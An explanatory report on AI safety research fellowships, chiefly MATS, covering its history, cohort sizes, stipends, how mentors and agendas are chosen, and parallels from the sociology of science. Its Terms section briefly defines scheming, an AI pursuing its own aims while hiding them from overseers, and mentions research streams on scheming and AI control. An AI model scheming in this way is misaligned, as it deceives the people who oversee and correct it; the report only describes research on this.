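# AI safety research fellowships and how they pass on research agendas

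## What are AI safety research fellowships, and how large have they become?

An AI safety research fellowship is a funded placement, usually about three months long, in which a newcomer does research under an established mentor. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether the systems pursue aims nobody intended or people misuse them. The field recruits many of its researchers through fellowships. The largest and best documented, MATS, began in late 2021 and has since had 631 participants, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. AI companies, research institutes and small non-profits run others. Besides technical skill, a fellow may pick up a mentor's research questions, view of what could go wrong with AI, and sense of whose work matters.

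Nina Panickssery was a software engineer at the payments company Stripe before joining MATS in summer 2023, according to MATS's alumni page *Nina Panickssery*. Her mentor was Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Her cohort trained remotely for four weeks, then did research in Berkeley, California, for eight, with a four-month extension to follow. She worked on a method for steering a language model. It takes the average difference between the model's internal activity on answers that show some behaviour and on answers that do not, then adds or subtracts that difference while the model writes. The resulting paper won an award at ACL 2024, a leading language processing conference. She took a research job at Anthropic and has since mentored several cohorts of fellows, according to MATS's longer profile, also titled *Nina Panickssery*.

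*My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes the stages in between for one applicant to the autumn 2026 cohort. The applicant first submitted a résumé, two essays and the names of referees. A week later, the applicant received two tests of about ninety minutes each, one on coding and one on research judgement, along with 14 questions from nine groups of mentors. Eight groups rejected the applicant. The ninth, OpenAI's safety team, held a 25-minute interview that began with a presentation on a paper the applicant had received the day before. An offer followed within days. The applicant spent 35 to 40 hours on the whole process.

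Fellows start by finding a project. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026), Boyd Kane describes spending about five of the twelve weeks on small trial experiments before choosing a project, and guesses that most groups choose within two weeks. Every Thursday, Kane and a teammate met for just under an hour with Kane's mentors, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, to show them the week's results and plan the next week's work. A research manager, who works for MATS rather than for the mentor, coaches fellows and helps with stalled projects. Fellows hand in a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. The summer 2025 symposium had ten talks and a poster session covering every project, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*.

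After the first three months, about three-quarters of fellows continue into an extension, which now lasts six to twelve months. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. Kane used the first part of the extension to submit a paper from home in Cape Town, and planned to spend the rest in London strengthening the results and looking for a job.

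### Terms

In this report, a *fellowship* is any fixed-term, funded research placement under a mentor, whatever its organizers call it, and a *fellow* is a participant. MATS called fellows "scholars" in its older documents. A *mentor* is the established researcher who supervises the fellow, usually while also working a full-time job. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour of a mentor's time each week.

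A *stream* is a group of fellows who share a mentor or set of co-mentors, with its own projects and admissions. In the Anthropic stream of autumn 2026, for instance, researchers pitched projects at an opening session, and fellows had about a week to try some before ranking them. Programmes group their streams into broader categories called *tracks*. MATS has seven: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building.

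A *research agenda* is a linked set of questions, methods and reasons for pursuing them that a group of researchers shares. For example, one stream listed in MATS's *Autumn 2026* works on a "science of scheming". Scheming, roughly, is when an AI system pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people who oversee it. The stream studies how inclined current models are to scheme. Its methods include measuring how far a model puts its overseers' approval ahead of what its developers wanted, and building "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it.

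A research agenda rests on a *problem framing*, an account of what could go wrong with AI and which part of it needs work. The scheming stream sees the danger as a deceptive AI system, so its fellows work on detecting and understanding deception. A biosecurity stream in the same cohort starts from engineered pathogens and studies protective equipment and shelters. The two streams have the same funder, but their fellows could disagree about nearly everything.

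A *theory of change* is the argument that connects a piece of research to a reduction in risk. For example, Naci Cankaya, a former fellow, studies ways to verify what AI developers are doing. The argument for this work is that countries will hesitate to promise restraint unless they can check on one another, so better verification makes agreements possible, and agreements lower the risk. Every step in such an argument is open to doubt, and newcomers often first hear it from a mentor who presents it already worked out.

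*Socialization* is how newcomers take on a group's skills, beliefs, standards and sense of rank. Kane arrived already believing that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas, was coming. After three months, Kane wrote, "I thought I did, but now I really feel it." A coding test would not detect this change in conviction.

### How MATS began

MATS started with one mentor and a six-week trial in late 2021. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group at Stanford University concerned with global catastrophes, ran the trial under the name ML Alignment Theory Scholars. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, and by "alignment theory" SERI meant reasoning about that problem from first principles rather than running experiments. The organizers asked discussion leaders from an introductory course, AGI Safety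 Fundamentals, to suggest promising participants, interviewed them, and paid those they chose for ten hours a week. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, did all the mentoring. Participants worked through his reading list and wrote an expanded explanation of earlier research he had picked. He judged the results, and those who passed went on to two months of research on a problem from his list of problems.

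This was a clear case of one researcher's agenda passing to a group of newcomers. SERI wanted more mentors and announced six for summer 2022. Hubinger stayed on, joined by Beth Barnes (who later founded the evaluation group METR), the theorist John Wentworth, Stuart Armstrong, Leo Gao and Alex Gray. That winter, SERI announced 17 mentors, including Neel Nanda (who studies the internal workings of neural networks), Owain Evans, Dan Hendrycks, and Nate Soares of MIRI.

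SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* sets out the organizers' theory of change. They thought the field was too young to know which agenda was right, so they wanted to back many, hoping that these would not all fail for the same reason. They also wanted fellows to develop original agendas and mentor others in turn. But they considered mentors' time the scarcest resource, and thought fellows did better to spend the first few months on their mentor's agenda than on their own. This is in tension with the aim of producing many original agendas. Whether fellows later leave their mentors' agendas is an empirical question, and the founders were counting on enough of them doing so.

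### Growth, money and places

The first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. The next had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, according to MATS's *Winter 2023*. Summer 2023 had 60 and 15, and summer 2025 had 98 and 57. The summer 2026 cohort, the largest to that point, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS. The number of mentors grew much faster than the number of fellows, from more than four fellows per mentor in summer 2022 to just over one in summer 2026. Fellows do not necessarily have a mentor to themselves, since many streams share fellows among several co-mentors. Some mentors also work with far more fellows than others. Nanda alone has worked with about 60 over the years.

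The range of research at MATS has also widened. The programme began by setting experiments aside, but by summer 2023 about a third of its projects were in evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do. Theory is now one of seven tracks, and MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security.

Until 2026 MATS ran two cohorts a year, one in summer and one in winter. When it opened applications for its first autumn cohort, MATS said the cohort was part of a move to three a year. The autumn cohort ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and the next begins on 19 January 2027 and lasts twelve weeks. The announcements for these two cohorts don't include headcounts, so the summer 2026 figures are the latest.

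Fellows work mainly in Berkeley and London, though some mentors accept remote fellows. MATS raised its stipend from $15,000 for twelve weeks in summer 2026 to $6,400 a month, or $19,200 in total, for the winter 2027 cohort. It will also cover that cohort's housing, meals and travel, and provide a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical work. Extension fellows will get $7,680 a month, according to MATS. The summer 2027 program, which runs from 1 June to 20 August, also offers $19,200, and applications open on 17 December.

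### Why outside universities

Universities ordinarily supervise new researchers, but in 2021 few academics could have supervised research in AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a careers non-profit, puts the number of people working full time on the risks of advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Professors able to take on a doctoral student in the subject must have been a small part of those few dozen, though this is an inference from the size of the field, not a count of supervisors. The early mentors' affiliations are consistent with it. MATS lists its summer 2022 mentors as coming from OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center, MIRI, EleutherAI and Aligned AI, none of which is a university.

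Degrees are also slow. A doctorate takes four years or more, a long wait for someone who expects decisive advances in AI sooner. The applicant who joined OpenAI's stream in autumn 2026 wanted a faster way into the field and gave up a place on a master's course in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

The funding also did not have to pass through a university department. The private funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $195,000 for the first programme and a little over $1 million for the second, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. SERI's organizers believed that many able people were staying out of the field for mundane reasons: they knew no mentors, had no peers to talk to, or could not take the financial risk. A stipend and a summer in a shared house in Berkeley address most of these problems.

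The separation is not complete, as Johannes Treutlein, a fellow in summer 2022, went on to a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, before joining Anthropic. But MATS has begun to compete with universities for more experienced researchers. In August 2026 it opened applications for a Residency of 6 to 24 months, with up to 30 places a year. One part of the Residency is for researchers who want a two-year staff job instead of a doctorate or postdoc.

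### The other schemes

The schemes can be told apart fairly well by who runs them and how hard they are to get into. The right-hand column below is a rough guide based on how applicants tend to rank the schemes, because comparable admission figures are scarce. The figures that exist agree with the ranking. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its 120 or so places in summer 2026, while SPAR accepted around 18% in the round described in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), though the rate varied widely between projects.

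| Scheme | Who runs it | How selective |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic, an AI company | Very |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI, an AI company | Very |
| MATS | An independent non-profit | Very |
| Astra | Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley | Very |
| PIBBSS | A non-profit that recruits from other disciplines | Very |
| GovAI | The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute | Fairly |
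| ERA | A non-profit in Cambridge, England | Fairly |
| LASR Labs | Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit | Fairly |
| SPAR | Kairos, a non-profit | Less |
| AI Safety Camp | A small independent team | Less |

SPAR and AI Safety Camp are part-time, and many people do them alongside a degree or a job before applying to one of the other fellowships. A company's fellowship draws its mentors mostly from its own staff. Kane describes MATS as more like a broker between fellows and mentors who work elsewhere. Companies also use MATS, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have streams there.

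The fellowships also differ in who chooses the project. Fellows on GovAI's research track pick their own, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. At MATS, it depends on the stream. In the autumn cohort, the mentors of a defensive cybersecurity stream assign the direction but let fellows decide how to pursue it, while a biosecurity mentor gives the fellow wide latitude to propose a topic.

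According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation, which run fellowships themselves, estimate that the field will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026. That is more than the thousand or so people who worked in the field full time in 2025, though someone who does two or three fellowships can be counted more than once. The summer MATS cohort is about 6% of that total, and three cohorts of that size would make up less than a fifth.

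Nearly all the detailed evidence about fellowships concerns MATS, and MATS produced much of it. Its main study of former fellows, *Alumni Impact Analysis*, is based on 72 replies, from 46% of the people in its first four cohorts. People whose careers went well may have been more likely to reply. MATS also reported that fellows' ratings of their own research taste, the judgement of which problems are worth pursuing, rose by an average of 1.35 points out of 10 in winter 2023–24. A survey at the end of the spring 2024 extension had 16 respondents, according to MATS. In a later analysis of where its alumni go, MATS cautions that their views of how much the programme helped are subjective and that the analysis has no control group. First-hand accounts such as Kane's are franker about daily life, but they come from people who got in and mostly enjoyed it. They are also scarce, and Kane wrote one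 because there was no recent one to read.

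## How do research fields turn newcomers into members?

Philosophers and sociologists have studied for decades how other sciences take in newcomers. Much of this work starts from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who argued that scientists know a great deal that they cannot put into words. He called this *tacit knowledge*. It includes practical skill, such as getting an unreliable instrument to work, and judgement. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he wrote that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea to start from.

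If nobody can state the rules, a newcomer has to learn them from someone who already follows them. Polanyi concluded in *Personal Knowledge* that "to learn by example is to submit to authority" (quoted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*). The apprentice has to copy the master before being able to judge whether the master is right, and picks up some rules that even the master doesn't know about. If Polanyi is right, a fellow can't at first adopt a mentor's research taste without also adopting the mentor's prejudices, because the fellow can't yet tell them apart.

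Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes how such learning works in physics. Students learn Newton's laws mainly by solving standard problems, until they can see a new problem as a version of one they have solved. Kuhn later called these model problems *exemplars*. Galileo, for instance, saw that a ball rolling down one slope and up another behaves like a pendulum, and Daniel Bernoulli later extended the comparison to water flowing out of a tank. Neither used a formula to find the similarity. A fellow who begins by extending a mentor's paper is also learning from an exemplar. Someone who has worked through Panickssery's steering method, for example, might start to see many kinds of behaviour as something one can add to or subtract from a model.

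Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's *Situated Learning* (1991) puts more weight on taking part in the work. It compares several kinds of apprenticeship. Apprentice tailors in Liberia began with hems and buttons, then sewed garments together, and only later learned to cut the cloth, where mistakes are expensive. Lave and Wenger called this *legitimate peripheral participation*, meaning that a newcomer takes a small but real part in a group's work, with the group's consent, and gradually takes a larger one. This can fail, as it did for some apprentice butchers in American supermarkets, who spent their days at a wrapping machine, out of sight of the people cutting meat, and learned little about cutting. Fellows skip the simple early tasks and run their own project within weeks. But a fellow who meets a mentor for an hour a week hears the mentor's judgments and may rarely see the mentor at work, which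 is closer to the butchers' position than to the tailors'.

Newcomers also have to become different kinds of researchers in different fields. Karin Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compares particle physicists at CERN, the European physics laboratory, with molecular biologists. An *epistemic culture* consists of the practices and arrangements through which researchers in a field come to know things. The physicists worked mainly as members of huge collaborations, while the biologists mostly had their own projects at their own benches. AI safety may contain several such cultures, since a theorist and an experimenter in the same MATS cohort count different things as results. A fellow who comes to resemble a mentor may therefore have picked up habits shared across a whole research track.

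### The TEA laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how scientists in different laboratories learned to build the same type of laser. Success was easy to judge, because a laser either works or doesn't. Collins had not heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote the paper, and added the idea after a referee pointed out that he had described it. "TEA" stands for "transversely excited atmospheric". Electricity passing through gas at atmospheric pressure tends to jump across in an arc, but a laser needs an even discharge. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem by sending very short pulses across the tube instead of along it. It had a laser running in early 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in 1970.

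By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later staff at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. One Canadian interviewee told him that a published article always includes enough to show that the work was done, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it.

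In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what the articles left out. The laser's circuit diagram shows that a wire joins the capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. People working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, so the wire had to be long. This gave it too much inductance (opposition to changes in current), and the laser wouldn't work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory had seen the capacitor held up in a metal frame, close to the electrode, and could copy the arrangement without knowing why it mattered.

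Personal contact could also spread mistakes. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of its electrodes, along with the impression that they needed very precise machining. A laboratory that tried to meet this standard found it impossible. But another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that not knowing this wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. The British universities saw one another as competitors and seldom discussed their methods with each other. Fellows who share an office can more easily find out that another mentor ignores a rule their own mentor insists on.

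Collins traced twelve transfers of knowledge about how to build a laser. In four of them, someone went to work at the source laboratory for a time, as a visiting fellow, a student on placement or a temporary colleague. The others relied on shorter visits and telephone calls. People twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times. If AI safety research is similar, a reading list or a research manager can help a fellow but can't replace a mentor who has done the work.

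Fellowships differ from this case because fellows may be learning which goals to pursue as well as how to pursue them. Every laboratory in the study already wanted a TEA laser, so contact only had to teach them how to build one. The laser builders could also see when they had failed, whereas a safety project can run smoothly, win a prize and still address a problem that didn't matter. And much of the technique in AI research is computer code, which people can copy exactly. Fellows therefore probably need mentors most for judgement, which Collins's study barely covers.

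Collins admitted that his case probably suited his argument unusually well, because it came from a new field in which much of the tacit knowledge took the form of visible equipment. Collins (2001) reports a similar problem, where a lack of tacit knowledge explained at least part of a delay in repeating measurements on sapphire. Pinch (2013) questions some of the examples Collins has used over the years and the conclusions he draws from them. The finding that nobody built the laser from papers alone is hard to dismiss, but it covers only a few laboratories and one device.

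### The phage group

Early molecular biology offers a better parallel for learning what to work on. At the end of 1940 Max Delbrück, a physicist who had moved into biology, met Salvador Luria, who was in New York working on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Luria later said that they were probably the only two people interested in phages from the viewpoint of molecular biology, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). One phage can become about 200 in half an hour. Delbrück and Luria wanted to know how phages copy themselves, and through this what a gene is.

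Most researchers at the time used phages they had isolated themselves, so nobody could compare results. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty", under which the group would concentrate on seven phages and one strain of bacteria. The following summer he started a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, according to the academy's memoir, *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*. Applicants had to pass a test of arithmetic, elementary calculus and exponential functions. The course ran for 26 summers and taught more than 400 people, from postdoctoral researchers to the eminent physicist Leo Szilard.

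About 130 people took the first ten courses, and at least 30 of them became recognized phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. That is a high yield for a summer course, and a large one for a field that began with two people. But the memoir concludes only that the course must have confirmed the students' "initial interest", and this caution is justified. Harvard's *Benzer Phage System* reports that the physicist Seymour Benzer had already decided to switch to biology after reading Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* when Luria suggested the course to him. James Watson, later famous for the structure of DNA, came to phage research because the same book had made Delbrück a legend to him. According to *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, Watson also said that the summer of 1948 at Cold Spring Harbor had "indelibly fixed" his approach to science. That summer seems to have given him a way of working,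 though he already admired Delbrück when he arrived. Nobody tracked how many applicants who failed the arithmetic test became phage researchers anyway.

The course taught laboratory methods, and Maloy, in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, stresses how often a new method lets scientists answer questions that were previously out of reach. The laboratory's leaders thought students learned more than methods. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1968) claimed in its annual report that students on its summer courses "often learned what was important to do" and then went home and did it. This is research taste, and MATS makes a very similar claim about its fellows. The laboratory's claim comes from the course organizers, who wondered in the same report whether their current courses were still worthwhile.

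In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins used the phage group to explain how specialties form. *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012) sets out the stages of his model. It starts with a few researchers who have come to see a problem in the same way, perhaps without knowing one another. They become a network when they begin to talk, write papers together and take on students. The network becomes a cluster when its members gather around a leader at one or a few institutions and start to think of themselves as a group. A cluster usually has at least three researchers with doctorates, plus students. It becomes a specialty once it has a regular way of training people and recruiting them into jobs in the field. By then its successful students have moved away and its members are no longer as close. In Mullins's view, most groups never become specialties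 because they lack a research programme, a place to train students or someone to organize them.

The model may make the history look more orderly than it was. *Phage Takes* quotes Delbrück as saying that the phage group "wasn't much of a group" and that its members simply told one another what they were doing and thinking. Harvey objects that Mullins never analyses how groups get their resources. That omission would matter in any account of AI safety, where one funder put more than $1 million into the second MATS programme.

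The first MATS trial was much like the phage course, with one researcher, a kind of entry test and a list of problems he considered important. MATS now provides the sort of regular training and recruitment that Mullins expected of a specialty. But the phage students learned one approach to one kind of organism, while MATS now has about 100 mentors who disagree about what the problem is. Delbrück's treaty deliberately made phage research more uniform, and this helped. Researchers use formal models of how a field should divide its effort to study when an agreement like this helps.

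Students on the phage course paid tuition, whereas AI safety fellows receive a stipend. Karl Gordon Lark applied to the course after Szilard's laboratory decided he should go, and asked for work to cover the tuition. The course accepted him but didn't offer him a job, according to Lark (2015). A stipend lets in people who could not have paid, but it also gives applicants a reason to sound more convinced than they are.

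Delbrück later tried to repeat his success with phage. From 1965 he organized eight workshops at Cold Spring Harbor on *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light. They lasted about two months each and drew more than 100 people in all, but *Phycomyces* never became the foundation of a discipline as phage did. The leader, place and format were much the same, so they alone can't explain the phage group's success. Phages were also a very good choice of problem.

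Good training does not reliably produce students who follow their teacher's approach. Mullins pointed out that Talcott Parsons, the leading American social theorist of the early 1950s, trained both Robert Bellah and Harold Garfinkel at Harvard. Bellah worked in Parsons's own tradition, which explains institutions by what they do for society. Garfinkel founded a rival approach that studies how people create order in everyday life. Anyone who thinks fellowships mould their fellows also has to explain why some students break with their teachers.

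### AI safety as an epistemic community

The main academic study of AI safety in these terms is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. It argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one *epistemic community*, whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Their ideas come from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) and research on threats to humanity's survival. The study describes qualitatively how this community sustains itself.

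Ahmed and colleagues examined four ways the AI safety community makes and spreads its ideas, according to a summary from CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy: online forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions on chosen questions. They found that building the community and producing knowledge support each other. To illustrate, they imagine a student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers in the evenings. Members then carry the ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations.

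Fellowships are not among the four, though they serve many of the same purposes. Fellows get career advice, produce research and meet people they may work with for years. They also have regular contact with one senior researcher, which a forum doesn't provide. If newcomers to AI safety do pick up tacit knowledge, they are more likely to do so in a fellowship than in a prize competition.

In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed explained how the study began. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was pouring money into the field, and she wanted to see how it would affect a small, close-knit community. Some computer science professors thought of the money as just another grant and used it to buy themselves out of teaching for a term. Ahmed also kept meeting people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they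 didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Membership is therefore a poor measure of whether someone has taken on a group's views.

Ahmed is a critic of the community, and her study appeared in a special issue about power in AI. Jacob Metcalf, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that the money creates a "funnel" that pulls scientists into one ideology. The study makes a good case that such a funnel exists, but it can't show whether people changed their minds, because it describes forums and prizes without recording what people thought before they found them.

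CITP reports that Ahmed's group also began a study of how alignment researchers work. A different approach is to look at the papers newcomers learn from. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations in some detail, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. This evidence is thin, since one person assessed only ten papers. Still, if Kuhn was right about exemplars, newcomers who imitate papers like these will learn to write candidly about limitations but not to ask others to repeat their experiments.

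### Why might fellows resemble their mentors?

Suppose a survey found that fellows agree with their mentors about AI far more than chance would predict. *Socialization* would explain this if the fellows had changed their views during the fellowship. It could equally be a *selection effect*, in which mentors chose fellows who already agreed with them, or fellows applied only to mentors they agreed with. The agreement could also have a *common cause*. If AI companies start hiring people to test models for dangerous abilities, mentors will move into that subject and so will fellows who want jobs, without either group influencing the other. A startling new model could also change the views of both groups at the same time.

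More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Kane arrived at MATS expecting human-level AI and left more convinced of it. Selection probably explains the initial belief but not the added conviction, which might have come from the mentors, the other fellows, or three months of AI news.

Measuring the views of both fellows and applicants who narrowly missed admission, before and after the fellowship, would mostly separate the fellowship's effect from selection and common causes. In an invented example, people rate from 0 to 10 how much of the danger from AI comes from deceptive systems. The mentor answers 9 and the average applicant answers 5. The applicants the mentor admits answer 7 when they apply and 8.5 when they finish, while the near misses go from 7 to 7.5 over the same months. The fellows finish 3.5 points above the average applicant's starting score. Two of those points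 were there when they applied, so they reflect selection. Another half point also appeared among the near misses, which suggests a common cause. The remaining point is the best estimate of the fellowship's effect.

That point might still have little to do with the mentor. A fellow in Berkeley spends far more time with other fellows than with any mentor, and the whole cohort's views may shift in the same direction. One could estimate the mentor's share by checking whether fellows move towards their own mentor's views more than towards those of mentors in other streams. Near misses can also help, because some join another stream, as the applicant who joined OpenAI's did.

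The timing and wording of the questions would matter a lot. The first survey would have to be anonymous and separate from the application, because applicants have good reason to agree with a mentor they hope to work for. Asking fellows afterwards what they learned from their mentors would not be an adequate substitute. Collins noted that people can remember who taught them to solve equations but not who taught them to use symbols, and tacit knowledge is more like using symbols. MATS fellows reported that their research taste improved, but their reports also don't show whose taste they acquired. Statistical studies of mentors and students in other sciences have far larger samples, but they also have to account for students choosing their supervisors.

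Former fellows' research may resemble their mentors' because of a common cause, such as demand from employers. If so, people who took the same jobs without doing a fellowship should resemble the mentors just as closely, and former fellows' research should change when demand does. If former fellows keep to a mentor's agenda after the jobs have moved elsewhere, the mentor's influence is the more likely explanation.

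A lottery would be better than any of these comparisons. When two mentors with different agendas would each take either of two applicants, the programme could assign the applicants by coin toss. Any later difference between the two groups of fellows, beyond what chance would produce, would then have to be due to their placement.

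## Who decides which mentors and agendas are on offer?

A fellow at MATS normally works on something a mentor already wants to pursue, so the choice of mentors limits what fellows can learn. One applicant with no technical background wanted to spend the programme thinking and writing about intelligence, but found that most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis. A few mentors do look for people like this, and one recently picked fellows who would be happy to sit and think for the whole programme without feeling they had to produce anything. MATS has also let people apply with their own research proposal, though its *Frequently Asked Questions* says this route is likely to be more selective than applying to a mentor.

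MATS calls its selection method a "chain of trust". Its staff choose advisers, the advisers rate people who want to be mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their projects. Staff have a say at every stage, but they mostly defer to people who know more, because they can't be experts in every branch of AI safety. Abram Demski, for example, tells fellows where his research stands, asks what interests them, and aims to settle on a topic by the second week, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*. His fellows have a real choice, but it is limited to questions close to his own, and they have it because MATS accepted him as a mentor.

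Mentors choose fellows. According to MATS (2026), each stream used to review its own applicants, but since summer 2026 a central review has come first.

### How the panel of advisers began

Ryan Kidd, now MATS's chief executive, picked the mentors for summer 2022 himself. He told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he mostly chose people whose writing had influenced him, along with some who happened to be around the offices where he spent time. When MATS got funding for a cohort twice the size, Kidd began to think this was an arbitrary way to decide the future of a field. The agendas a young field emphasizes can shape it for years, so a few casual choices might have lasting effects.

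In winter 2023–24, MATS's executives still chose the mentors, after considering the views of experts they trusted. They kept the founders' aim of backing many agendas, which they called a "diverse portfolio of research bets". On this view, a mentor's value depends on who else is in the cohort. A tenth interpretability mentor may add less than a first governance mentor, even if the interpretability researcher is the better scientist. The executives also worried about accidentally steering the field, since a cohort of about 60 was large compared with the roughly 500 technical researchers then working on AI safety. After that cohort, MATS announced that it would set up an advisory board of senior figures to improve its decisions and make itself accountable to more people.

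Kidd got the idea from forecasting, where groups of people who have thought about a question for a long time sometimes do better than the general public. Unlike forecasters, though, an adviser who gives an agenda 8 out of 10 may never find out whether they were right.

MATS tries to check its choices, for instance by looking at where former fellows get jobs. But Kidd told Haimes that MATS relies partly on the same advisers to decide which employers are good. Advisers who overrate an agenda will probably also overrate the organizations that pursue it, so this check could easily miss their mistake. MATS also looks at citations, which depend less on the advisers, but a paper can be widely cited without making AI any safer.

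### Winter 2024–25

The best-documented round is winter 2024–25, when 87 people applied to be mentors. Together they hoped to take about 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have 80 places. To find advisers, MATS staff listed about 100 candidates, cut the list to about 30, and invited those. The twelve who were available came from non-profits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and AI safety funders.

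Most of the advisers worked in more than one field. Six worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and six on control, the search for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Five worked on governance or security. Only one worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what agents are and how they behave.

Advisers mostly rated applicants whose areas they knew. They gave each applicant an overall score from 1 to 10, suggested how many fellows the applicant should have, said how confident they were, and declared any conflict of interest. The median applicant had four reviewers, and all but one had at least three.

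MATS then looked mainly at average scores, taking confidence and conflicts into account. As a rule of thumb, it accepted everyone who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some people between 5 and 7 who would add variety, partly to make up for possible biases in the panel. In some neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' opinions.

Averaging puts divisive agendas at a disadvantage. Suppose two of four advisers think an agenda is the field's best hope and give it 9, while the other two think it is hopeless and give it 4, for an average of 6.5. Another agenda, which all four consider respectable, gets 7 from each and is accepted outright. Yet the divisive agenda might be the better choice for someone who wants bets that won't all fail together, because the respectable one may rest on assumptions that most of the field already shares. MATS staff can choose to correct for this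 when an average falls between 5 and 7.

MATS used some discretion in applying its rules. It accepted one person who came forward after it had expected to settle the numbers, because they were very prominent in the field. Some mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, so it offered more fellows to other mentors and turned to its waiting list. It ended up with 77 fellows.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
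|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

Interpretability researchers made up 28% of the mentor applicants but only 18% of the accepted mentors. Oversight and control rose from 21% of applicants to 29% of accepted mentors, and evaluations from 16% to 21%. The shares for governance and AI agency (which covers agent foundations and cooperation between AI systems) were nearly the same in both groups. Interpretability mentors had more fellows each than the others, about 2.6 compared with 1.3 in governance, so the track still had 23% of the fellows.

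Interpretability and control had the same number of advisers, but their applicants fared very differently, so advisers favouring their own fields seems unlikely to explain the difference. MATS had said after the previous winter that it wanted fewer mentors in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks) and more in evaluations, oversight and control. Its staff may have used the middle band to carry out that plan. Interpretability researchers may also judge their own field harshly, or the applicants may have been weaker. Average scores for each track would help distinguish these explanations, but the published figures don't include them.

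### Later rounds

Competition among prospective mentors has grown quickly. MATS accepted all of them in summer 2022, 44% in winter 2024–25 and 27% for winter 2026. The 2022 figure is a little misleading, because Kidd was choosing whom to approach that year. Still, more people now want to mentor than there are places, and 115 people applied to mentor for summer 2025.

In a later round, apparently for summer 2026, 275 people applied to be mentors and about 30 advisers reviewed them. Kidd told Haimes that MATS rejected about 80%. That seems inconsistent with the summer 2026 cohort's roughly 100 mentors, who would be more than a third of 275. Perhaps some mentors joined a colleague's stream without applying separately.

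MATS accepted roughly the top 10% of these applicants outright, rejected the bottom 40%, and had its staff decide on the rest. Staff judged returning mentors by ratings from earlier fellows and MATS staff. For new mentors, they listed agendas they thought deserved more support, accepted applicants who worked on those, and filled the remaining places on merit. Kidd estimates that about half of accepted mentors came from this middle group. This gives MATS's own staff much more influence than the phrase "chain of trust" suggests.

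It also gives unusual agendas a chance to be included. Kidd argues that most of them are long shots, but that 20 different long shots add up to a large part of the portfolio. Whether this produces real variety depends on how much the agendas differ from one another, and on whether the people writing the list can think of agendas that neither they nor the advisers already find interesting.

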